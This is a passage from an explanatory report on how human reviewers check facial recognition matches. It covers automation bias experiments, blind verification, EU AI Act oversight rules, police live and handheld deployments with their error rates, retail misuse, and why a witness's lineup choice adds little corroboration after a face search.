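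The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, even though 18 per cent of the volunteers asked about identifications made by other people distrusted them, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about identifications made by computers. Knowing a colleague's answer may therefore bias a reviewer about as much as knowing the software's.

The effect was real but moderate. Howard and colleagues describe it as a full step on their seven-point scale of certainty, but that applies only to the middle of the scale, and the average shift was 0.39 of a step. A police reviewer is also nearly always in the same position as the "same person" group, because the software has returned every candidate as a possible match. The relevant comparison is therefore between that group's 25 per cent and the 19 per cent for unlabelled pairs, and their margins of error overlap.

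Labels still influence people who have been told to ignore them. In the first experiment of *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), the researchers warned 30 students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels. The students then judged 210 pairs. When a pair showed the same person, they were right 81 per cent of the time with a correct label and 72 per cent with a wrong one. When a pair showed different people, accuracy fell from 69 to 61 per cent, although each student saw only three such pairs with a wrong label.

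The effect was much larger when a mask covered part of one face. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports a repeat of Howard's test with 150 members of the public and a second study with 497 others. In the second study, some people heard that the software was right 95 per cent of the time and others heard 65 per cent, but the labels were actually right half the time. The table gives the share of false pairs that people accepted.

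| Faces | Labelled "different people" | Labelled "same person" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 16% | 21% |
| Mask | 13% | 33% |
| Mask, software described as 95% accurate | 21% | 32% |
| Mask, software described as 65% accurate | 24% | 29% |

People were no less confident about the masked faces in the first study, so they apparently didn't notice how much they were relying on the label. Their agreement was also weaker evidence that a match was right. Suppose a reported match has a 50 per cent chance of being right before review. If someone accepts it after seeing bare faces and no label, that chance rises to about 83 per cent. If the face is masked and the label is "same person", it rises only to about 64 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the mask itself, but how much is unknown because no group judged masked faces without labels.

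The researchers recommend making reviewers aware of the software's errors, because the overall influence of the labels fell by roughly half when people were given an accuracy rate. But the table suggests that this would help police much less. False acceptances under a "same person" label fell only from 33 per cent to 32 or 29 per cent. Most of the improvement came from people becoming more willing to accept pairs labelled "different people", which police reviewers rarely see.

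### Time pressure

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public 78 hard pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants recorded an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

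The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. They relied on it more when they had less time, changing their answer in 17.7 per cent of the two-second trials compared with 14.8 per cent of the ten-second ones.

When the system was wrong, people who had been right often changed their answer. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 per cent with a two-second view, 45 per cent with five seconds and 31 per cent with ten. The difference between the time limits wasn't statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Accuracy still fell considerably with ten seconds, so giving reviewers more time would not be enough to keep their judgement independent.

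### Hiding scores, ranks and case facts

Stewart and Kukucka recommend removing candidates' personal details, hiding their scores and shuffling their order. They did not test any of these remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The case for withholding information is strongest for facts about the suspect. A conviction doesn't help the reviewer compare faces, and in the experiment it strongly influenced whom people chose. It can also be counted twice, if the reviewer picks a candidate partly because he has a record for theft and the investigator then treats the record and the face match as separate reasons to suspect him. Facts that could clear a candidate, such as having been in prison on the day of the crime, should go to the investigator after the comparison.

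Hiding scores is easy, and it is safer than telling reviewers to ignore them. The benefit may be small, because random scores did not change anyone's final choice in the American experiment and the percentages had no clear effect in the Italian one.

Shuffling the candidates would mean that the first face is no longer usually the one with the highest score, though reviewers would still tend to favour it. This does little harm in a list of ten, because a reviewer can look carefully at every face, but in a list of 50 or 200 it could put the right person behind dozens of strangers. An agency with long lists could shuffle the top ten and show the rest only if the reviewer rejects all ten.

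Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had died before it. Anyone who picks one of these faces has certainly made a mistake, so the agency can use these choices to measure errors in real work. If five of the 15 faces on a list were of this kind and looked as convincing as the others, about a third of all wrong choices would be one of those five.

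### When a score can help

A reasonable argument for showing the score is that a reviewer who sees only "match" cannot tell a result that barely passed the threshold from one far above it. A reviewer who understands the score can be more careful with borderline results.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested members of the public in London on 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 showed different people. One group of 54 saw the software's similarity score and an explanation of the threshold, while another group of 56 saw only its verdict. Everyone answered once without the software's help and again with it.

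Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling true pairs from false ones. But the people who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "same person". Their confidence also changed as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones, whereas people who saw the score changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold.

This is good evidence that showing a score is better than showing only a verdict for checks such as passport control. It is much weaker evidence about police searches, because the software in the experiment made no mistakes, so Mueller and colleagues could not test whether a score helps people reject a false match. A close lookalike may well have a high score. An agency could get some of the benefit by waiting until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, then showing the score and how often matches with similar scores on similar images have proved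 correct.

### Recording an opinion first

Forensic scientists call this general approach linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first records what the evidence alone shows, then receives further information in stages and documents any change of mind. For a face search, the reviewer would describe the probe image, compare the candidates and write down an answer before seeing the scores.

Participants in the time pressure experiment recorded their own answer first, and it was on the screen when they saw the system's answer. They still changed their minds, and were about as likely to do so when the system was wrong as when it was right.

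| First answer | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

In total they switched to a right answer 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times, so the advice corrected far more errors than it caused. That depended on the system being right about 92 per cent of the time. When police search for someone who isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and deferring to the software can only add mistakes.

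Reviewers who record an opinion before seeing the system's score may still be biased by it, but their notes preserve evidence of that bias. If a reviewer's note reads "probably different" and the final report gives a match, a supervisor or defence lawyer can ask what changed. The agency could require the reviewer to justify the change by pointing to a facial feature rather than a high score.

Choosing better reviewers may also help. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the people who were most accurate with the software's help tended to be those who were already accurate without it. The participants were again members of the public.

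### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

In blind verification, a second person repeats the comparison without knowing what the first one decided. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for withholding the first decision. In it, 195 members of the public watched short clips that imitated CCTV footage, then decided whether a face was the one they had seen. Before some decisions, they read the supposed verdict of a super-recogniser. When the person was in the clip, a verdict of "match" made participants more accurate, more confident and faster.

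This agreement looks like confirmation, even though the second person has partly borrowed the first one's answer. People with better face memory were just as susceptible, but only one participant was good enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about how police super-recognisers would behave.

If two reviewers each accept 20 per cent of the false matches they see, and their errors are independent, both will accept 4 per cent of them (0.20 × 0.20). If they always make mistakes on the same faces, both will accept the same 20 per cent, and the second reviewer will catch none of the false matches the first accepted.

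Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some false matches look convincing to almost everyone. In the next example, each reviewer again accepts 20 of 100 false matches, but most of the 20 are close lookalikes.

| Type of false match | Number | Chance that each reviewer accepts it | Accepted by one reviewer | Accepted by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
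| Close lookalikes | 20 | 80% | 16 | 12.8 |
| Others | 80 | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100 | 20% on average | 20 | 13 |

The second reviewer now removes seven of the 20 errors, compared with 16 if the errors were independent. Real reviewers probably share many of their errors. Mueller and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9 between the average ratings that separate groups gave to the same false pairs. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so two individual reviewers would agree less, but the same faces clearly tended to fool people in every group.

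In these figures, hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second matters less than the errors they share. In Howard's experiment, a "same person" label raised false acceptances by about six percentage points. If knowing the first answer raised the second reviewer's false acceptance rate from 20 to 26 per cent, and the errors were otherwise independent, 5.2 per cent of false matches would pass both reviewers instead of 4 per cent. The effect could be larger in a police station, where the first reviewer may be a senior colleague.

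For verification to be blind, the second reviewer has to review the whole candidate list. If they receive only the face that the first reviewer chose, they can tell what the first reviewer decided. The investigating officer's check in England and Wales isn't blind either.

Requiring two people to agree also loses true matches. If each reviewer recognises 70 per cent of them and their errors are independent, the agency keeps only 49 per cent. It could send disagreements to a facial examiner instead of dropping them. The two reviewers can also discuss a difficult case once both have recorded an answer. Curley and colleagues describe earlier research in which pairs working together did better than individuals, partly because the weaker member adopted the stronger one's answers.

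Reviewers with different skills may make fewer of the same mistakes. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did. Examiners may agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. In the test by Towler and colleagues, super-recognisers tended to be wrong on the face pairs for which examiners answered "inconclusive", so an examiner and a super-recogniser together may do better than two of either.

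### Averaging independent judgements

A vote discards how sure each reviewer was. If one reviewer is somewhat certain that two faces match (+1 on a scale from −3 to +3) and another is absolutely certain that they don't (−3), the vote is tied, but their average rating is −1, which leans towards the faces belonging to different people.

Averaging works because one person's mistakes partly cancel another's. For two equally accurate reviewers whose errors have a correlation of *r*:

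typical error of the average = typical error of one reviewer × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

If two reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation between them, *r*, is 0, and averaging their judgements reduces the typical error by 29 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 13 per cent. If both reviewers always make the same error, averaging brings no improvement.

Phillips and colleagues showed in 2018 that averaging an algorithm's ratings with ratings people made independently could improve accuracy. Letting people see the software's answer and then decide for themselves has worked less well. Hua's participants reached 78.9 per cent with help from a system that scored 92.3 per cent on its own, and none of Mueller's participants matched the software's perfect score. A program, or someone other than the reviewer, should therefore combine the ratings.

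The gain from pairing people with face recognition software may be smaller in police work. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* suggests that in earlier research on such pairings, people probably helped mainly by recovering true matches the software had missed, and a police reviewer never sees those matches. Police would also need to average the human ratings with one another or with a second algorithm's ratings, not with those of the algorithm that ran the search.

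### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act bars organisations from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database.

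EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the second check if they consider it disproportionate. A police force cannot drop the check merely because it is inconvenient, but the exemption can remove the safeguard from uses in which a mistake can lead to detention or deportation.

The Act requires separate checks but does not expressly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. Under its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and recording both checks automatically in the system's logs may be enough. A force could arguably comply by having a colleague confirm a match that is already on the screen. National rules or police policy would have to require a blind comparison.

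The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027.

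## Checking live alerts on the street, in shops and at borders

An officer who answers a live alert has only seconds to compare two faces, because the person is still walking. At 1.4 metres a second, they cover 14 metres in ten seconds and may turn a corner before anyone decides whether to stop them. However, unlike someone reviewing a CCTV image, police can also go and ask the person who they are.

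### From the camera to the stop

The sequence below follows police descriptions. The scores and times are invented, and a real stop can be faster or much slower.

| Time after the camera films the face | What happens | Distance walked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 second | The software finds a watchlist photograph that scores 0.66, above a threshold of 0.64, and sends an alert | 1 metre |
| 1 to 8 seconds | An operator compares the two pictures and finds the person on the live video | 11 metres |
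| 8 to 15 seconds | The operator sends nearby officers a description or both pictures | 21 metres |
| 15 to 40 seconds | Officers find the person, look at the face again and decide whether to stop them | 56 metres |
| The next few minutes | Officers ask for a name and documents, check police records, and release or arrest the person | None |

The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* says that before officers approach anyone, they should consider how similar the pictures are, the similarity score, and environmental and technical factors. The force says that an alert alone does not give officers grounds to arrest someone or use their other powers. Official rules do not always control who receives alerts. In New Orleans, for example, officers received them outside those rules.

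The Straits Times, in *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, describes two alerts at Victoria in May 2026. Officers questioned one man briefly and let him go, because his alert concerned court restrictions rather than an arrest warrant. About half an hour later they stopped another man, handcuffed him and waited with him for a police van. Even when a match is correct, officers have to find out why the person is on the watchlist and whether that justifies an arrest.

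The operator usually has better pictures than someone reviewing CCTV. London's watchlist of about 17,000 people consists mainly of custody photographs and leaves out CCTV stills because they are not accurate enough. Police also choose where to put the cameras. In Croydon, south London, they used 15 fixed 8K cameras to get 80 pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras*. With a 30-degree lens, an 8K camera, whose image is typically 7,680 pixels wide, could record that many from about 11 metres away. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide would record about 20 with the same lens and distance.

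### What changes when review takes seconds

Operators seldom face a queue of alerts. Western Australian police had 292 alerts in 100 deployments, or about three per deployment. But operators have to check each alert quickly because the person is walking away.

Facial examiners lose their advantage over students when they have only two seconds, whereas super-recognisers remain very accurate. A force would probably do best to test applicants at the speed the job requires and choose the most accurate.

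Operators still need training on when not to act. The ICO found that the Metropolitan Police did not refresh its training for live systems or officially record completion rates, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

An operator who is unsure must still either send officers after the person or let them go, so they cannot report "inconclusive". Police may not find a wanted person again after letting them go, whereas a mistaken stop seems easy to put right, so an unsure operator has a reason to send officers.

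The officers in the street then look at the face again, but they already know that the operator thinks it matches. They may also misread the person's behaviour, since an innocent person may look startled when officers stop them.

Seeing the person face to face helps less than one might expect. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare people in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the cards that showed someone else. A stop is useful mainly because it gives police other information, such as a name, a date of birth or fingerprints.

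### Early trials in London and South Wales

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments for a study they published in 2019. They could analyse 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 of these as not credible and accepted 26. Of those 26 people, officers lost four in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the match was wrong for 14 of them and right for eight.

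Only 19 per cent of the alerts led to a confirmed match, and nearly two-thirds of the people officers stopped were not the person on the watchlist. Reviewers rejected many bad alerts but accepted at least 14 false ones. Nobody checked the identities of the people in the rejected alerts, so some of those alerts may have been correct.

South Wales Police had similar problems with many more alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, its system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct. In 2018 Bethan Davies and colleagues at Cardiff University evaluated the force's system and suggested calling it "assisted" facial recognition, because officers made the final decision. The force has since greatly reduced its incorrect alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*, which also reports that £3.5 million of spending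 had led to 93 arrests.

*Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) shows that false alerts outnumbered correct ones in England and Wales every year from 2017 to 2020. In 2025, up to 26 September, there were 1,898 correct alerts and 13 false ones. At London's Notting Hill Carnival, 95 of 96 alerts were false in 2017, compared with two of 98 in 2025. The consultancy that compiled the totals was arguing for national expansion and relied on police forces' own records, but the improvement is too large for a few misclassified alerts to explain.

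More accurate software also changes what operators expect. At the rate implied by the 2025 totals, an operator who handled five alerts a shift would see a false one about every 29 shifts. Automation bias may be strong by then, because nearly every alert the operator has accepted was correct.

### Current error rates and what they measure

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests through live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its own summary, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The Straits Times reports that the force's cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in that period and produced 10 false alerts. South East Londoner reports that 0.56 per cent of the force's alerts in 2025 were false.

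The force also ran a six-month pilot with the fixed cameras in Croydon, which ended in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces in 24 operations, leading to 173 arrests and one false alert. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras must have run for about 100 hours and scanned nearly 80 faces a minute. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports that officers monitored them remotely and found wanted people in less than half the time that van deployments took.

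Western Australia's trial ran from June to October 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which nine were incorrect. Police made 122 arrests. They identified and spoke to another 146 people, all registered sex offenders.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | About 0.6% | 962 |
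| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | Probably under 0.6% | 173 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | 122 |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% | 0 |

Western Australian police publish the share of scanned faces that produce a false alert, 0.00065 per cent. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 3.1 per cent, or about one in 32. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that an earlier interim update counted eight incorrect alerts among 209, from 905,000 faces. That was 0.0009 per cent of faces but 3.8 per cent of alerts.

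The railway trial shows how much the rate of false alerts per face scanned can differ from the share of alerts that are false. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *Metro* (2026). The rate of false alerts per face was about the same as in the rest of London, but every alert was false because the system had not picked out anyone on the watchlist. By the time the trial passed 500,000 faces, it had cost £320,000 and still produced only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

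The average passer-by's chance of a false alert also understates the risk for some people, because the errors fall on those who look like someone on the watchlist. Such a person may trigger alerts repeatedly. If the errors fell at random, someone who passed a London camera 500 times a year would have about a 1 in 600 chance of a false alert.

Eight of the ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged were Black, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. If half of those at risk of a false alert were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, but if a fifth were Black, it would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Working out which proportion is closer to the truth requires knowing who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlists. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues say in *Just saying…5 things the High Court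 in the Thompson case thinks* that no systematic public data of this kind exists.

Police did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, but spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The operator's check therefore prevented at most four mistaken stops, since officers may have failed to reach some of those four people. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that officers correct many of the mistakes by talking to people in the street.

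Police usually delete the watchlist after each deployment, so nobody can later work out whether a wanted person walked past without an alert. If 100 people on the watchlist pass a camera and the system recognises 60, the published number of false alerts is the same as if it had recognised all 100.

A low false alert rate may be a sign that the system misses people. London's 3 million faces produced 10 false alerts, but would have produced about 500 at the rate the laboratory measured for NEC's software with a threshold of 0.60. A higher threshold could explain much of the difference, and blurred and turned faces in a real crowd could explain some of it. Both would also make the software miss more wanted people. A force could measure the miss rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist, sending them past the camera and counting how many trigger an alert.

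Independent researchers have little else to check. The Metropolitan Police has not released its full evaluation of the Croydon pilot. According to Statewatch's *England*, the force said the results would appear in an annual report around October 2026. It had not published that report when the government set out its plans for a facial recognition law that autumn, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Statewatch also reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the force's own count of arrests since the start of 2024, which rose from over 1,700 in January 2026 to around 2,500 in May.

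### Shaun Thompson's stop and court case

On 23 February 2024 a live system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a watchlist photograph of his brother, who was wanted for a crime of which Thompson was the victim. Officers told Thompson he was wanted, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*. When he asked what for, they said they were there to find out. They threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints, and let him go after 30 minutes.

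Ball writes that pictures of a passport on Thompson's phone eventually satisfied the officers. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, Thompson says his passport and bank cards were not enough to convince them. Both accounts may be true of different moments in the half hour.

Brothers can look so alike that giving the operator more time might not have prevented the stop. The identity check should have ended it much sooner, because officers can compare the full name and date of birth on a passport with the watchlist entry. Officers who have already decided that the alert is right may take a different name as evidence of a false identity. A shared surname can also seem to confirm the match.

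Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, deciding that the policy's limits were clear enough. The policy allows live cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests that someone police are looking for will be present.

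The judgment does not show that Thompson's stop was justified. The court considered only a policy the force adopted in September 2024, about seven months after the stop. It did not decide whether officers follow that policy or whether the cameras are effective, and it heard no developed case on racial discrimination. The force has paid Thompson a settlement, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. The new policy removed some broad watchlist categories, such as victims and associates of other people on the list.

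Thompson has decided to appeal. The government plans a law on police facial recognition and an independent body with the power to pause deployments. This body could examine how officers handle alerts, which the court could not do in this case.

### Searching with an officer's phone

*Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reported that Merseyside Police had put a face search app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area. West Midlands Police has begun searching with images from officers' body cameras.

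The Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot of a handheld facial recognition app involves 100 officers, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. They may use the app after an arrest or detention. They may also use it if they believe someone has committed a recordable offence, cannot establish who the person is, and suspect that the person has refused to give their details or given false ones. In both cases they must first try other reasonable methods of identifying the person. The app returns only a potential match, which a trained officer must consider alongside other information before accepting it.

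West Midlands Police may apply a looser rule at protests. An officer told the force's ethics committee that the decision to search would depend on a policing purpose and a reasonable belief that "the group will cause disruption". Under that rule, police could search for someone because of the people around them.

A phone photograph taken at close range is much better than most CCTV stills, but the person may have no custody photograph, in which case any candidate the search returns is the wrong person. If 100 officers each ran one search a week for six months, and half of the people had no custody photograph, the 2.7 per cent false positive rate measured for Cognitec's software would produce about 35 wrong names. Other software or a different threshold could produce far fewer, and a larger gallery could produce more.

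A wrong name links the person being checked to someone else's police record. The Metropolitan Police wants the app to warn officers about people with a history of carrying knives, escaping custody or self-harm. A false match could lead officers to handcuff a harmless person because of someone else's knife conviction, or to miss a medical risk in someone too ill to correct them. Before acting on a warning, officers should confirm the name with something other than the face, such as fingerprints or a question that only the right person is likely to answer correctly.

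In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and look up their identity and immigration status. Representative Bennie Thompson said in 2025 that ICE officials had told his staff that they treated a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. The British instruction, by contrast, is to weigh the result against other information.

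In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported testimony that immigration officers had searched twice for a detained woman's face in Oregon, and that the app had returned two different names. At least one had to be wrong, so the officers could not reasonably have treated either result as definitive. One documented case does not show how often this happens, but a rule that lets officers disregard a birth certificate removes an obvious way to discover such a mistake.

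### Shops and venues

A shop's watchlist often records little more than an employee's suspicion. Gikay (2026) notes in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework* that many safeguards for public authorities, such as equality impact assessments, do not apply to private businesses. British shops have mainly relied on a data protection rule that lets them process biometric data when necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts.

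Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used live facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused it of using poor-quality images and of failing to test the system's accuracy or train staff properly about false matches. According to the commission, employees followed and searched customers, accused them in front of others and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

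The system also produced more than 900 alerts for one watchlist entry in five days, at over 130 shops across the country. No one could have visited all those shops in that time. A central reviewer who saw the alerts together could have noticed the problem without comparing any faces, but each shop's staff saw only the alerts from their own shop.

Shops in Britain have ejected innocent customers after different kinds of error. In 2024 staff at a Home Bargains shop searched a woman's bag and made her leave after Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to retailers, wrongly matched her with a suspected thief. Facewatch later admitted the mistake. In 2025 two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester ejected Danielle Horan because she was on the watchlist for stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. In early 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's in London told Warren Rajah to leave after an alert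 about someone else.

Better face comparison would have helped only in the 2024 case. The system matched Horan's face correctly, and checking the till records would have cleared her. Rajah was not on the watchlist, and staff only needed to compare him with the picture in the alert. A shop should review the evidence of theft before adding anyone to the watchlist, and a second employee should confirm who triggered the alert before anyone speaks to the customer.

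A venue can also use a correct match for reasons unrelated to safety, and comparing the faces more carefully does not prevent this. In 2022 Radio City Music Hall in New York correctly identified a lawyer who was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a show, and turned her away because her firm was suing a business connected with the venue's owner.

### Travellers whom automatic gates refuse

When a passport gate refuses a traveller, an officer compares the traveller's face with the passport photo and checks the passport. These officers therefore correct different mistakes from officers who answer live alerts. They can let through a genuine traveller whom the software failed to recognise, but they may never see an impostor whom the gate accepted.

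In an invented example, 100,000 travellers include ten people using someone else's passport. The gates refuse 2 per cent of the genuine travellers and nine of the ten impostors. Officers then see about 2,000 genuine travellers and nine impostors, so about one person in 220 is an impostor. If they accept 14 per cent of the impostors, as the Australian passport officers did, one or two of the nine will get through, along with the one the gates accepted.

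Officers could do worse than this, because impostors are so rare that an officer may turn away almost nobody all day and begin to assume that the gate's refusals are mistakes. But a refusal by the gate can also make a genuine traveller look suspicious, much as a "different people" label does. The officer should look for an ordinary reason for the refusal, such as glasses, a new beard or an old photograph, and then compare features that it would not affect. Sending the traveller back through the gate is quick, but it gives an impostor another chance to pass.

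The official data on live cameras at Holyhead, in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, now run to February 2026. They list two alerts, both correct, from 10,264 faces, which is too few faces to show that the system is as accurate as London's. Even if it produced a false alert for one face in every 3,400, nearly 90 times London's rate, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Two February entries each record an arrest without any alert, so either the alert count is incomplete or something other than the camera led to those arrests.

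### What an error costs in each setting

| Setting | Harm from a false match | Harm from a missed match | What can reveal a false match on the spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police camera | A stop, perhaps with handcuffs or a threat of arrest | A wanted or missing person walks past | Identity documents or fingerprints |
| Police phone search | Another person's name, record and warnings | Officers may have to identify the person at a police station | Fingerprints or questions |
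| Immigration phone search | Detention of someone with a right to stay | Officers may release someone without that right | Documents, if officers accept them |
| Shop or venue | A public accusation and a ban | A known thief may steal again | A second look at the alert and the original evidence |
| Passport gate | An impostor enters the country | A genuine traveller waits for an officer | Usually nothing, because the gate has opened |

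A brief police stop usually does less harm than an arrest or detention, but officers can stop an innocent person in front of neighbours or colleagues, and the camera may flag the same person again the next day. The effects of a shop's mistake can also last. Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to find out that he was not in its database.

An agency or business should therefore set its threshold according to how easily its staff can discover a mistake. Police who will accept a passport can tolerate a few more false alerts than a shop whose staff have only a picture on a phone. If officers may disregard a birth certificate, no threshold is safe, because almost any false match can lead to detention.

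## Finding other evidence before a lineup or an arrest

Before a face match leads to a lineup or an arrest, an investigator should be able to identify evidence, independent of the match, that links the person to the offence. Without such evidence, police still have only a lead.

In the shop theft example, police might learn any of the following about a candidate.

| Finding | Does it depend on the face match? | What it adds |
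| --- | --- | --- |
| A detective thinks the candidate looks like the thief | Yes | Almost nothing, because it repeats the comparison |
| A shop assistant picks the candidate from a lineup | Partly | Less than it seems, because the software chose someone who looks like the thief |
| The candidate has a conviction for theft | Partly | Little, because many people in a custody gallery have one |
| The candidate lives near the shop | No | Something, though thousands of other people do too |
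| The candidate's phone was near the shop at the time | No | A lot, if few people were there |
| The stolen bag is in the candidate's flat | No | A great deal |

The software picks candidates by their faces alone, so a wrong candidate looks like the thief but is no more likely than other people in the gallery to have been near the shop. Suppose a candidate has an even chance of being the thief, and phone records would place the real thief near the shop 90 per cent of the time but a wrong candidate only 2 per cent of the time. The chance that the candidate is the thief rises to about 98 per cent if the records place him there and falls to about 9 per cent if they don't, so the check can also clear an innocent person.

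A wrong candidate from a national database could live anywhere in the country. An address hundreds of miles from the crime is a good reason to find out where the candidate was that day, but it doesn't clear them, since people travel.

### Why a witness's choice is weak corroboration

In a photo lineup, police show a witness the suspect's photograph among photographs of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. American police commonly use six photographs in all. A witness who picked one at random would choose the suspect one time in six, so picking the suspect looks like good evidence.

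This reasoning fails after a face search, because the software may have searched millions of photographs for the face most like the offender's. Police then usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect or fit the witness's description. An innocent suspect may still look more like the offender than anyone else in the lineup, so an honest witness with a fairly good memory has a reason to pick him. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports that Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, made this point to the *Washington Post*.

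A high score on a clear image may itself be a good reason to suspect someone. But a witness who then picks that person from a lineup adds little evidence, because the software and the witness are both responding to the same resemblance. Showing the lineup to another witness doesn't solve this, because the same lookalike can fool both witnesses.

Witnesses make serious mistakes even without face recognition. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *State legislation would change police lineups*, 27 per cent of American exonerations involve mistaken witness identification. Guidelines for the American Psychological Association therefore recommend that police have evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup.

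### The Notre Dame experiment

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching a larger gallery makes an innocent suspect more likely to be picked from a lineup. They recruited 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana and used police photographs of eight Black men as the offenders.

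Each participant completed six lineups, each with a different offender. They studied a photograph of the offender, then sorted eight more photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. This usually took one to five minutes, and they had to sort them all correctly before going on. After a minute's break, they saw six photographs one at a time, said whether each showed the offender, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10 if they picked someone.

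Some lineups included the offender. In the others, the researchers replaced him with an innocent man from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. They chose the man whom ArcFace, the open-source algorithm used in earlier experiments, ranked as most similar to the offender. The five fillers stayed the same for each offender.

| Lineup | Picked the offender or the lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked no one | Average confidence when picking anyone |
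| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offender present | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
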